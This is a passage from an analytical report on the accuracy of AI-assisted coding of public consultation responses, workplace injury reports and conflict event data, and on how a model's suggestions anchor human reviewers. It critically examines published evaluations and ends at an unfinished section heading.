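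In live use on 32 questions, officials started with the tool's list of themes and read a random sample of responses before editing it. Measured against the edited list, the tool found 90% of the main themes, and officials kept 91% of the themes it proposed. When people had worked from scratch, without seeing the tool's themes, they had produced matches for only half of them. Better models and the looser test in live use, which counted an unedited theme as a match, may explain part of this difference.

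The department says that with human review the chance of finding every main theme approaches 100%. The live pilot can't confirm this, because a theme that the tool and the officials both missed appears on neither list. The random sample offers some protection against missed themes. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, the department's calculator gives a sample size of 120 responses to be about 95% sure that every theme appears at least once.

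A random sample is much less likely to catch rarer themes. At the ferry office, 1.5% of reports mention overheated batteries, and a random sample of 120 reports would include none of these about 16% of the time. On average it would include fewer than two, and an analyst might not create a theme for so few. The separate search for golden insights should help, but the department tested it only against lists that officials had made by editing the tool's output.

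### One tool, tested blind and in live use

After settling the themes, the department tested how well the tool assigned them to responses. In the blind test, people assigned themes to about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's answers. In the live pilot, social researchers reviewed the tool's answers for 720 responses and changed any answers they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Live pilot |
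|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Raw agreement is high in both columns because most themes are absent from most responses, and two labellers agree on many of these absences. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

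The live pilot and the blind test had no questions in common. Six of the seven live questions came from a consultation on booking driving tests, and the seventh came from a transport survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from surveys of paid online workers, and the other three came from a public call for ideas on transport. The blind test used themes written by people, while the live pilot used themes that the tool generated and officials edited, which probably suited the tool better. The department had also upgraded its models by the time of the driving-test consultation. Given these differences, the rise from 0.75 to 0.93 should not be attributed entirely to reviewers seeing the answers.

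The gap is mostly in precision. In the blind test, the tool found most of the themes that people had assigned but added many others. In the live pilot, reviewers kept almost all of its themes. This would be expected if people accept plausible themes that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The labelling method in the blind test may also contribute. For the eight survey questions, a theme counted only if at least two of three people chose it, so when the tool assigned a theme that only one person had chosen, it was scored as a false positive.

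Other results in the evaluation suggest that seeing an earlier answer does influence reviewers. Two researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question, with a kappa of 0.77. To save time on two other questions, each researcher labelled one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Their agreement on those questions was 0.99. The samples were small and the questions differed, but a better model can't explain the higher agreement, because people did both the labelling and the reviewing.

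The question that produced the 0.77 figure also provides the only blind comparison between the tool and two of the department's own researchers. The tool's kappa with them was 0.60, well below their kappa with each other. On the Kharkiv survey, where reviewers could see and amend the tool's output, agreement was higher with the tool (0.92) than between people (0.75). Each comparison covers only 50 responses, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

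In a much larger blind comparison, three trained online workers labelled each response to the eight survey questions. On every question, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, with kappa higher by 0.02 to 0.05. This is better evidence than any of the Consult trials that a model can be about as consistent as people at this task. However, the workers' agreement with each other was a modest standard, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.54.

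The department also used the survey responses to test for demographic bias, with labels that the tool hadn't influenced. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on three questions. However, the respondents had all signed up for paid online surveys and only seven had no formal qualifications, so the test provides little evidence about people who find it hard to write a response.

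### Majority votes among models

The Consultation Analysis Tool uses several models to classify each response and assigns a theme only if more than half of them select it. The department found that this improved the mapping of responses to themes, especially the ranking of themes by frequency.

Majority voting reduces errors when the models make different mistakes. If three models each judge whether a ferry report is about crew fatigue, and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent. But if all three misread "I'd been on since four" in the same way, they would agree on the wrong answer. The tool's models all belong to the Gemini family and are likely to share some errors, so the real gain is probably smaller than this example suggests.

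Live reviewers found that the tool sometimes assigned a related theme without enough evidence in the response, and occasionally misread whether a comment was positive or negative. Voting might not remove these kinds of errors.

A majority vote among people has a similar effect on the reference labels. On one survey question, the tool's kappa was 0.53 with the individual workers and 0.83 with the majority of the three. The tool's answers were the same in both calculations. The vote removed many of the workers' individual mistakes, which had caused much of the apparent disagreement.

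The department had hoped to use the models' internal probabilities to flag doubtful answers. This failed because the models assigned a probability close to 1 to every answer the department tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong. The department now suggests using differences between the models' answers to pick out difficult responses for people to read, but it hasn't tested this.

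### Single responses and overall rankings

The teams behind both tools put less weight on errors in single responses than on the accuracy of the overall findings. The Scottish results show how much these two kinds of accuracy can differ.

On the second Scottish question, reviewers added theme D to 14 responses and removed it from 13, so its total rose from 61 to 62. Anyone looking at only the totals would see almost perfect agreement, although reviewers had changed the coding of 27 responses.

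The tool did worse on Theme A of the same question, which reviewers removed 84 times and added 16 times, reducing its total from 318 to 250. Theme B rose from 277 to 329 and became the most common theme. The Incubator for AI says that the top three themes remained the same, though their order changed. It also found that reviewers' changes tended to involve a few themes, so rewriting the descriptions of those themes might fix many errors at once.

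Across the Scottish questions, themes usually moved about one place or less in the rankings, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. The DWP rankings were steadier, with the 140 themes compared moving half a place on average and only four moving three places. Part of that improvement may come from leaving rare themes out of the DWP comparison, since the Scottish one included them.

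Rankings can also stay the same when all the totals are too low. The DWP reviewers' changes added a net 12,549 theme assignments, or about one for every six responses. If the reviewers were right, Consult had undercounted substantially, but the undercount was spread over many themes and so barely affected their order.

The Department for Transport makes a broader case for tolerating such errors. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share of respondents who mention a theme isn't an estimate of the share of the public who hold that view. A common view isn't necessarily the one that should influence a decision, and human coders make mistakes too. In its guidance, the department therefore prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. It makes review of individual mappings optional and asks officials to focus on the theme list and on reading responses when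 they write the report.

This is a reasonable use of limited time when one theme is far ahead of the next, but it works less well when themes are close together. In the blind test, the correlation between the tool's ranking and the human one averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. On one question it was only 0.51, because two thirds of the themes had nearly the same number of mentions and small errors changed their order. The department is right that such a result looks worse than it is, but officials still shouldn't rely much on the order in such cases.

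Published reports don't always follow the department's advice about percentages. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help identify themes, listed the five most common themes in 361 answers about people's priorities for the water system. The third, fourth and fifth themes appeared in 11%, 10% and 9% of the answers. Those percentages are about four answers apart, so a few sorting errors could change the order of the themes.

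The Department for Transport gives its users a confidence interval for each percentage, but the interval leaves out the main source of error, which is the tool's sorting mistakes. Software repeatedly draws random samples from the sorted responses and measures how much the percentage varies between them. This shows how much the result might change with a different set of respondents, assuming the tool sorted every response correctly. The driving-test consultation had about 25,600 responses per question, so a theme found in 10% of responses would have an interval of roughly 9.6% to 10.4%. If the tool had wrongly assigned one in five of those responses to the theme and missed no others, the true figure would be 8%, far outside the interval.

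### Consultations in which staff still read everything

Some teams have used these tools alongside manual review. DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) summarises a call for evidence that ran from February to April 2025 and received 800 responses. According to the plan's UK government page, staff reviewed every response to each question both by hand and with AI tools.

According to the summary in *Insights*, the evaluation of that exercise found that ThemeFinder, Consult's sorting software, helped staff identify the main themes faster, but they still had to read all the responses to write the full report. Staff considered the mapping trustworthy and felt it reduced bias. The UK government later described the technology as accurate in this exercise, but the summary's only evidence of accuracy is that staff trusted the mapping, and it gives no error rate.

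A tool saves much less time if staff still read every response. The local-plan pilot described by MHCLG Digital tested PlanAI, a tool from Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool. In its first trial, the time needed to analyse the responses fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Planning officers would lose much of that saving if they then read every comment themselves. Otherwise they would depend on the tool's summary, and the time figures don't measure how accurate it is.

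Policy experts at the Independent Water Commission individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups had sent in their own formats. The commission used Consult to help with answers to its set questions. About 96% of its 50,114 responses came through organised campaigns, some of which it had to analyse separately because their questions didn't match its own. Having experts read the long submissions protects detailed evidence from sorting errors, but it means that such errors fall mainly on members of the public, who were the large majority of those answering the set questions.

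The Department for Transport's call for evidence on net zero ports received an average of 34 responses per question, few enough for the team to read them all. The team also looked at all of the tool's mappings and was satisfied with them, but didn't calculate a score.

For a consultation on the future of the railways, the department's officials read the responses and identified themes themselves before comparing their list with the tool's. This saves less labour than editing the tool's list, but it prevents the tool's answers from influencing the officials' first reading. If a theme appears on only one list, officials can go back to the responses to check whether it should have been on the other.

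## Evidence from the monitoring of incidents, injuries and events

Injury reports, incident reports and news stories mostly describe events, whereas consultation responses express opinions that two careful readers can interpret differently. If a roofer falls from a ladder and breaks his wrist, experts can usually agree that the injured part is the wrist, which gives evaluators a firmer reference label. Researchers can then measure the error rates of models, of people doing the same work themselves, and of model output that people have reviewed. They have measured models fairly often and people less often, but there are hardly any figures for reviewed output.

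### Workplace injuries

The US government has used software to code injury reports for more than a decade. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, employers write short answers about what an injured employee was doing, what happened and what caused the harm. The bureau converts these answers into codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event (such as a vehicle collision) and the source (such as the vehicle). Before the 2014 survey, people did all the coding, choosing from thousands of codes.

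The bureau tested its software on 1,000 cases that a panel of experts had recoded. It trained the software on other cases, then compared the software's codes and those from the ordinary manual process with the panel's. Slides that the Bureau of Labor Statistics presented in 2019 give the share of codes that matched:

| Field | Software | Manual process |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
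| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Source | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |

The software did better in every field, but it still got more than a third of the event codes wrong. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, a paper on a later version, acknowledged that the earlier versions made "plenty of errors".

The manual figures are more surprising. They appear to cover the whole manual process, which the slides describe as coding, then regional review, then national review and a set of automatic checks. If so, nearly half of the event codes were still wrong by the panel's standard after two rounds of human review. The slides don't give the first coder's accuracy, so they don't show how many errors the reviewers removed.

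The software learned from codes that people had assigned, yet it outperformed those people. One likely reason is that many human errors are scattered. If five coders read similar descriptions of a collision and two of them choose different wrong codes, the right code is still the most common, and the software learns to choose it. But the software also learns any mistake that most coders share. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, a 2024 bureau presentation, listed measuring such inherited biases as future work.

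In regular use, the software estimates the best code for each field and assigns it only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold. People code the rest. The software assigned 26% of occupation codes in the 2014 survey, about 85% of all codes in 2019 and about 92% in 2021–22. Since the 2021 survey it has used a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models.

Under this arrangement, the software assigns 92% of the codes and people assign the difficult remainder. The bureau's description doesn't mention anyone routinely checking the codes that the software assigns with high confidence, and without such checks people have little influence on the overall error rate. If the software is wrong on 10% of its codes and people are wrong on half of theirs, the overall error rate is about 13%. If people made no mistakes, it would still be about 9%.

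The rate in actual use can't be worked out from the 1,000-case test, because the software now assigns a code only when its confidence is high, people code the harder cases, and the bureau has changed the software since the test.

The bureau has overridden the threshold at least once. For the 2020 survey, it had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the disease was new and common. This was sensible, since software can assign a wrong code with high confidence to a kind of case it has never seen. But the keyword rule was crude. It would miss a report that a nurse "caught the virus from a patient" and would select one about a sprained ankle in Corona, California, although the second mistake takes up only a little of a coder's time. The bureau later added COVID-19 cases to the training data and went back to having the software code such cases.

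The Bureau of Labor Statistics faced a larger change with the 2023 survey, when it adopted a new version of its injury classification and had to convert the training data to match. Accuracy under the old codes may not predict accuracy under the new ones. The Department of Labor (2025) still listed the software in its inventory of AI uses.

None of these figures measures what happens when a person reviews the software's suggested code. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021), a request for approval that appeared online years later, describes an experiment on this that the bureau planned around April 2015. Participants would code the job titles in 24 fictional injury reports, some with suggested codes and some without, and the researchers would compare their answers with expert codes to measure people's accuracy alone and with suggestions. The document contains no results.

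The researchers planned to use online workers because the bureau had too few coders of its own to study. They also feared that a bad first experience would permanently put the coders off the suggestions. When a description is too vague, the bureau's coders often call the employer back for more information, which the software can't do. A test based only on the written description doesn't measure this advantage.

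### Factual fields and fields that need judgement

Moeller, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Somewhere Between Tool and Teammate*, propose two factors that help predict which fields a model will get wrong, which is useful to an office that can't review everything. Their study, from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, used an AI-assisted system to fill in 56 variables for each of 15 mass-casualty incidents, drawing on several public documents per incident.

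One factor is "information density", or whether the documents state the relevant information explicitly and consistently. The other is "construct transparency", or whether the variable is concrete and observable or requires interpretation. The number of people killed in an attack, for example, is concrete, and most reports will give it. The attacker's motive may be missing or differ between reports. On this account, analysts should leave the death toll largely to the system and spend their time on the motive.

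Moeller and colleagues use consistency, stability and alignment with expert judgement to assess whether the system is reliable enough for operational use. Only alignment with expert judgement bears directly on error, because a system that gives the same wrong answer every time is still perfectly consistent. None of the three measures the error rate after an analyst has corrected the system's coding.

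The injury data fit the proposal fairly well. A report usually names the injured body part, and the software was about 87% accurate on that field. Choosing an event code takes more interpretation, and the software was about 62% accurate there. The difference in the number of codes between the two fields may explain some of the gap.

The people who coded injuries had the same difficulty, with their accuracy falling from about 85% on body parts to 52% on events. A field that is too hard for the model may therefore need human attention, but people may often get it wrong too. An office that sends all its event codes to ordinary coders might end up with more errors than if it had kept the software's answers.

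The MIT AI Incident Tracker has similar trouble with judgements of severity. It uses language models to classify reports of harm involving AI from the public AI Incident Database. The models rate the severity of 10 kinds of harm, assign a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and classify the cause, the type of risk and its subtype.

No one manually reviews the models' classifications, so any errors go straight into the tracker's published charts. The project reports that its models sometimes invent details and that their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of the scale, but it doesn't report how often either happens. Clustered ratings would be a serious fault in a government hazard monitor. If a model rates almost everything 2 or 3 out of 5, a fatal accident and a minor one can get similar scores, and staff who start with the highest scores may not reach the fatal one quickly.

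MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with people. In a blind evaluation, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the original reports, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating. They often disagreed at first. Their initial agreement was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. It may be harder to agree on how serious a harm was than on whether a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice.

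On three of the five classifications, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read all eight models' explanations for their risk levels and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

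That result is weaker than it sounds, because MIT developed and tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents. MIT plans to set aside other incidents for later tests. The sample is also so small that a model could match the consensus on all 10 and still be wrong on about a quarter of incidents in general.

The comparison with people also favours the models. Each model's score measures agreement with a consensus, while the human score measures agreement between two individuals. Discussion should have removed many individual mistakes from the consensus. The Department for Transport's consultation tool gained a similar advantage when evaluators compared it with a majority of workers instead of single workers. If MIT had compared each reviewer's original answers with the consensus, the comparison would have favoured the reviewers, because they helped to write the consensus.

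### Protests and conflicts in the news

Governments have long funded systems that turn news reports into records of protests, threats and violence. DARPA, a US defence research agency, began funding one of the best known, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), in 2007 to help military commanders follow and forecast crises. Another, GDELT, was designed to collect as many events as possible, even though some would be false.

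GDELT and ICEWS both relied heavily on word patterns and dictionaries, which produced some strange records. Saraf and Ramakrishnan found in *EMBERS AutoGSR* that GDELT recorded a protest because Pope Francis hoped to "demonstrate the power of prayer". ICEWS recorded another protest after a Venezuelan opposition leader called off a march.

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, published in *Science*, that GDELT and ICEWS both had major problems with reliability and validity. Singer reported in *Study*, a university news article about the research, that only 21% of GDELT's protest records referred to real protests. ICEWS did better on this measure but often counted the same protest more than once. It agreed with SPEED, a database that combined human and automated coding, on only 10.3% of protests.

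The GDELT figure directly measures the system's false positives. The 10.3% is harder to interpret because low agreement between two databases doesn't show which one is wrong. No database built from the news can include a protest that journalists never reported, however carefully people review its records.

Naren Ramakrishnan, a co-author of the *Science* article, also helped build a rival system called AutoGSR, with funding from the US intelligence community's research agency. AutoGSR picked out news stories about protests in 10 Latin American countries and suggested each protest's date, place, reason and participants. Two analysts accepted or edited the suggestions, and a third settled any disagreement.

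In late 2015, Saraf and Ramakrishnan compared the system's records with those of a separate team of 15 to 18 experts who coded protests by hand. They don't say outright whether the results describe the system's own output or the records that analysts had reviewed. Reviewed records seem more likely, because analysts validated every story the system classed as a protest. If so, the comparison is a rare measurement of error after review, but it doesn't include the error before review.

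Outside Brazil, precision was usually above 0.7 and often above 0.9. Recall varied more, from perfect or nearly so in several countries to only about half of the protests on the experts' list in Argentina. Saraf and Ramakrishnan's description of AutoGSR's results as "near perfect" is therefore generous. The procedure may explain the low recall in Argentina. Analysts saw only the stories the system had classed as protests, so they could remove false ones but couldn't restore any it had filtered out.

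In Brazil, precision was 0.27 in November and 0.21 in December. The system had mistakenly collected stories from a live news site, and it counted successive reports on the same protest as separate events. An analyst reading one of those stories might find every detail correct, because the errors came from the choice of sources and the failure to recognise duplicates. The team fixed the problem by removing the extra sources.

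A record could earn partial credit even if its date was several days off or it named the wrong city. This may be why precision and recall were mostly high in Mexico even though AutoGSR's daily protest counts had a correlation of only 0.26 with the experts' counts. A government watching for a sudden wave of protests would care about the daily counts.

AutoGSR saved labour. Its analysts worked 75 to 100 hours a week, while the hand-coding team worked 258 to 358. But Saraf and Ramakrishnan treated the hand-coded list as the truth and didn't measure its errors, which may have been considerable. *Constructing an Annotated Corpus for Protest Event Mining* (Makarov, Lorenzini and Kriesi, 2016) cites a test in which two people coded 1,000 news reports and agreed with each other at an F1 score of only 0.45 on the top event types. Some of AutoGSR's apparent false positives may have been real protests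 that the hand-coders missed.

### Language models and event data

Language models can follow written coding rules that were difficult to apply with older systems. For example, one widely used set of rules codes a prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and the decision to end it as yielding. A program that searches for the words "hunger strike" can't distinguish between these three events.

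*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, openly available models on 1,033 examples of this kind, with 15 categories. It measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names, and 0.633 when also given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. An older dictionary-based program did much worse, but a specialised system with hand-written rules for telling promises from completed acts scored 0.824.

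The models did better on broad distinctions, scoring 0.893 at separating cooperation from conflict even without the extra guidance. An official who follows the general level of tension between two countries could therefore rely on these models more safely than one who needs to distinguish threats from attacks.

He and colleagues also reversed the order of the entries in the detailed instructions without changing any definitions. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the answers changed. Each example has only one right category, so when two answers differ, at least one is wrong. The average error rate across the two orders must therefore be at least 10.6%, and an office could calculate this minimum for its own model without any reference labels. Rearranging the instructions between quarters could also distort trends, making threats seem to rise when nothing in the news had changed.

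Language models' errors can also run in one direction, so they don't cancel out in the totals. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, using reference labels from ACLED, a project that records political violence and checks its data in several stages. One general-purpose model, Gemma, labelled up to 18% of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. A monitor using it would undercount battles and overcount attacks on civilians.

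General-purpose models also changed their answers in up to 34% of the Nigerian cases and 67% of the Cameroonian ones when Muki and Owolabi added phrases that described an armed group as illegitimate. Reports from a conflict often come from one side or the other, so these models' answers might partly reflect which side wrote the report.

Training on ACLED's own data greatly reduced these problems. The four general-purpose models, all small, were right on 65% to 79% of Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of Cameroonian ones. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on about 81,000 African events from ACLED were right on 94% to 97%, and added phrases almost never changed their answers. These scores may overstate how well the trained models would work in live monitoring, because the tests used ACLED's short event descriptions instead of raw news reports. The models also learned ACLED's way of labelling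 events, including any habitual mistakes.

Muki and Owolabi conclude that current models shouldn't monitor conflicts without human oversight, but their experiments compare models with ACLED's labels and don't measure what a reviewer would add. The share of errors a reviewer must catch to improve the output depends heavily on the model's error rate. By the formula for error after review, an analyst who wrongly changes 2% of correct answers would have to catch more than about 5% of the errors of a model that is wrong on 30% of events. The models trained on ACLED's data were wrong on only about 3% of Nigerian events, like the stronger model in the ferry example, so she would have to catch most of their errors to improve their output.

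## How the model's answer influences the analyst

An analyst usually reads each item with the model's answer already on the screen, and that answer affects which errors she catches. Researchers have studied this influence using school improvement plans, policy interviews, community conversations, tables of company emissions and medical images. The school plans and the emissions tables come closest to what a government inspectorate reads. None of the main experiments used incident reports or complaints.

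### Influence, bias and justified reliance

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgement, wherever the first answer came from and even if it contains no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing an offender's sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they had rolled.

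When the model's answer is a number, researchers can measure how much it influences analysts' own estimates. The anchoring index in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) is near zero if an anchor, here the model's answer, has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. In its usual form, the index compares two groups that see different anchors. Suppose one group of ferry analysts is told that about 300 reports mention fatigue and another is told 500. If the second group's estimate is 100 higher than the first's, the index is 100 divided by the 200 between the anchors, or 0.5.

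Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of making the effort to look for information oneself. A classic definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts the output.

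An analyst can show anchoring without automation bias, or automation bias without anchoring. Suppose the model doesn't assign the theme "crew fatigue" to a report that says, "I'd been on since four." An analyst is anchored if she reads the whole report but takes the remark as a comment on the rota because the model left the theme out. She shows automation bias if she sees that the model has assigned one plausible theme and doesn't read the report. Researchers can't distinguish the two if they record only the final answer.

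An analyst who follows a model that is usually right isn't necessarily biased. Suppose she and the model each judge whether a report concerns fatigue. The model is right 90% of the time, she is right 80% of the time on her own, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 reports, and the model will be right on 18 of those. If she can't tell which 18, her best policy is to accept the model's answer every time, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%. She will also give up a right answer on the other eight. An experimenter who counted only those eight would conclude that she had automation bias, although she couldn't have done better.

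An analyst relies too much on the model when she could have scored higher by following it less, for instance because the report plainly contradicted the model's answer. Without a blind reference label, an experiment can show that suggestions change people's answers, but not whether the answers got worse.

Relying on the model can defeat the purpose of a review even when the reliance is justified. An analyst who always defers to the model returns its report unchanged, so her detection rate is zero. To remove errors, she needs knowledge that the model lacks, or at least the ability to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

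### Accepting wrong answers and missing what the model left out

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. At the ferry office, an analyst makes an error of commission if she leaves the label "engine-room fires" on a report about a burning e-bike battery, and an error of omission if she fails to add "crew fatigue" to the report on the deckhand's fall.

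The analyst can check a wrong theme against the text, but to find an omitted one she has to compare the report with two dozen themes that aren't ticked. In a well-known medical experiment cited by *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), incorrect prompts from detection software caused readers to miss cancers that they had found when they read the same images unaided. Reviewers in the Consult trials did notice omissions, adding more themes than they removed, but nobody knows how many they overlooked.

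Errors are probably harder to notice when they are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of aviation, medical and military studies by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained complacency and automation bias as results of how people allocate limited attention. If the model is wrong on 20% of reports, an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each will meet an error about every 100 seconds. If it is wrong on 3%, she will meet one about every 11 minutes. Most of her careful reading will then find nothing, so she may well start to read less carefully.

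The attention theory suggests that reviewers miss more errors when a model is usually right, but the main experiments don't test this. In some, people saw a real model's answers, which often differed from those of unaided people. In others, the researchers planted far more errors than an accurate model would make. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, for example, four of the seven scored tables contained an error. Detection rates from such experiments may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a good model's work. Beck and colleagues also varied whether the supposed AI got the first three tables all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven. But three tables are too few to show how people would review after an afternoon of correct reports.

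### Policy experts and school improvement plans

In an early experiment, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four experts in international policy analyse transcripts of hour-long interviews about India's AI policy, with and without suggestions from GPT-4. The experts first listed the topics in four transcripts. The two who started from the model's 22 topics settled on 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions. The two who worked unaided settled on 27.

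All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which the model had missed. One was "policing and surveillance", which appeared in only 6% of the paragraphs, but the experts insisted on keeping it. Like the ferry office's battery theme, this topic is uncommon but matters a good deal to someone who knows the field.

The experts next assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of four other transcripts. Each expert worked on one transcript unaided and another with the model's suggestions. Their average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. Their average speed rose from 96 words a minute to 225.

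Results varied widely among the experts. One expert's agreement with the model rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. The latter also had the largest gain in speed, from 87 words a minute to 330. Two others sped up by 18% and 133%, and interruptions made the fourth expert's timings unusable. In this small group, then, an expert could work much faster without agreeing much more with the model. But each expert read a different transcript in each condition, so some of the variation may come from the transcripts.

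Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted the design for government documents and added a warning about anchoring. They used 23 improvement plans that Missouri school principals had written for the supervisors who evaluate them. The study compared a model alone, analysts alone, analysts who saw the model's suggestions, and analysts who saw them along with the warning, which explicitly told them to be sceptical of the suggestions.

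Six analysts first read the same 11 plans and listed topics. Two worked unaided, two saw the model's suggestions, and two saw the suggestions with a warning. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions eight, and the warned pair 11. The warned pair's list shared seven topics with the model's own list of eight, more than either of the other pairs' lists did, so the warning didn't make them ignore the suggestions. After an hour's discussion, all six analysts agreed on 13 topics, five of which the model had missed, including attendance.

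In both studies, some analysts had worked without the model's list and could raise topics missing from it during the discussion. If everyone in an office starts from the model's themes, the discussion includes no analysts who worked without them.

Each analyst then assigned the 13 topics to 12 more plans, four alone, four with suggestions, and four with both suggestions and the warning.

| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and warning |
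|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Model's precision against these labels | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's recall against these labels | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The precision and recall figures measure the model's accuracy against the analysts' labels. The model missed almost half of the topics that unaided analysts identified. Its scores were higher against the labels of analysts who had seen its answers, as analysts do in any non-blind evaluation. The study treated the unaided labels as the truth and had no independent standard, so it didn't measure whether assisted analysts were more or less accurate than unaided ones.

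Akter and colleagues compared how often analysts assigned each of the 13 topics and found no statistically significant difference between the conditions for any of them. They conclude that anchoring may affect how analysts work without changing which topics they find. But with a sample of only 12 plans, the study could easily have missed a real change. For example, unaided analysts found attendance in 31% of the passages, the model in about 19% and analysts with suggestions in about 27%, and a gap of that size was well within the margin of error.

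The direction of the differences is more suggestive. The model assigned 12 of the 13 topics less often than unaided analysts did, and analysts who saw its suggestions assigned 11 of the 13 less often. The suggestions seem to have made analysts slightly more likely to omit topics, as the model did. Analysts who had also read the warning assigned seven topics more often than unaided analysts and six less often, as one would expect if the warning had removed this effect. But the differences are small and the topics came from the same passages, so this is weak evidence at most.

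The speeds need similar caution because every analyst worked alone first, then with suggestions, and then with suggestions and the warning. They had the most practice by the last four plans, which may fully explain why they were faster. When the researchers analysed the times from the first 11 plans, unaided analysts averaged 384 seconds per plan and analysts with suggestions averaged about two seconds less. The warned analysts averaged 126 seconds less, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only the model alone was clearly faster, at about one second per plan.

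Akter and colleagues took their cost figures from other publications. They put the model's cost at no more than $0.004 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), or about four cents for a plan of 1,000 tokens, and the cost of human analysis at about $48 per document per analyst. The $48 figure comes from work on medical records and doesn't fit these plans, since $48 for 384 seconds would be $450 an hour. At any sensible wage, if suggestions save no time, an assisted analyst costs as much as an unaided one plus a few cents, so an office saves money only on documents that no analyst reads.

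### Larger experiments with online workers

Six analysts are too few to support firm conclusions. Schroeder and colleagues, whose New York experiment showed how suggestions inflate a model's score, recruited 410 online workers and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The labels chosen by at least three in five workers overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them.

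The effect also appeared with another model, Llama 3.1. The overlap with its suggestions was 65%, and its F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from people who had seen its answers. People followed the suggestions closely whether the heading was "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, an earlier medical experiment, found that bad advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or from an AI. Both results point to anchoring, which any confident first answer can cause, more than to a special trust in AI.

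People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. But they did no better on simple questions testing whether they understood the task, and people in all conditions failed these about 12% of the time. They also took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 without, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. An analyst's confidence after a review is therefore poor evidence that the review worked.

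Unlike these studies, the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had expert answers against which to check people's decisions, so it could separate missed errors from false corrections. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Lack of knowledge evidently produces false corrections as well as missed errors, and simply urging reviewers to be more suspicious would lead to more false corrections.

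A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had also completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they made more false corrections. Suspicion was bound to improve accuracy in this experiment because most of the answers were wrong. With a model that is wrong on 3% of reports, the sceptics' extra false corrections could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught.

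### Trained professionals

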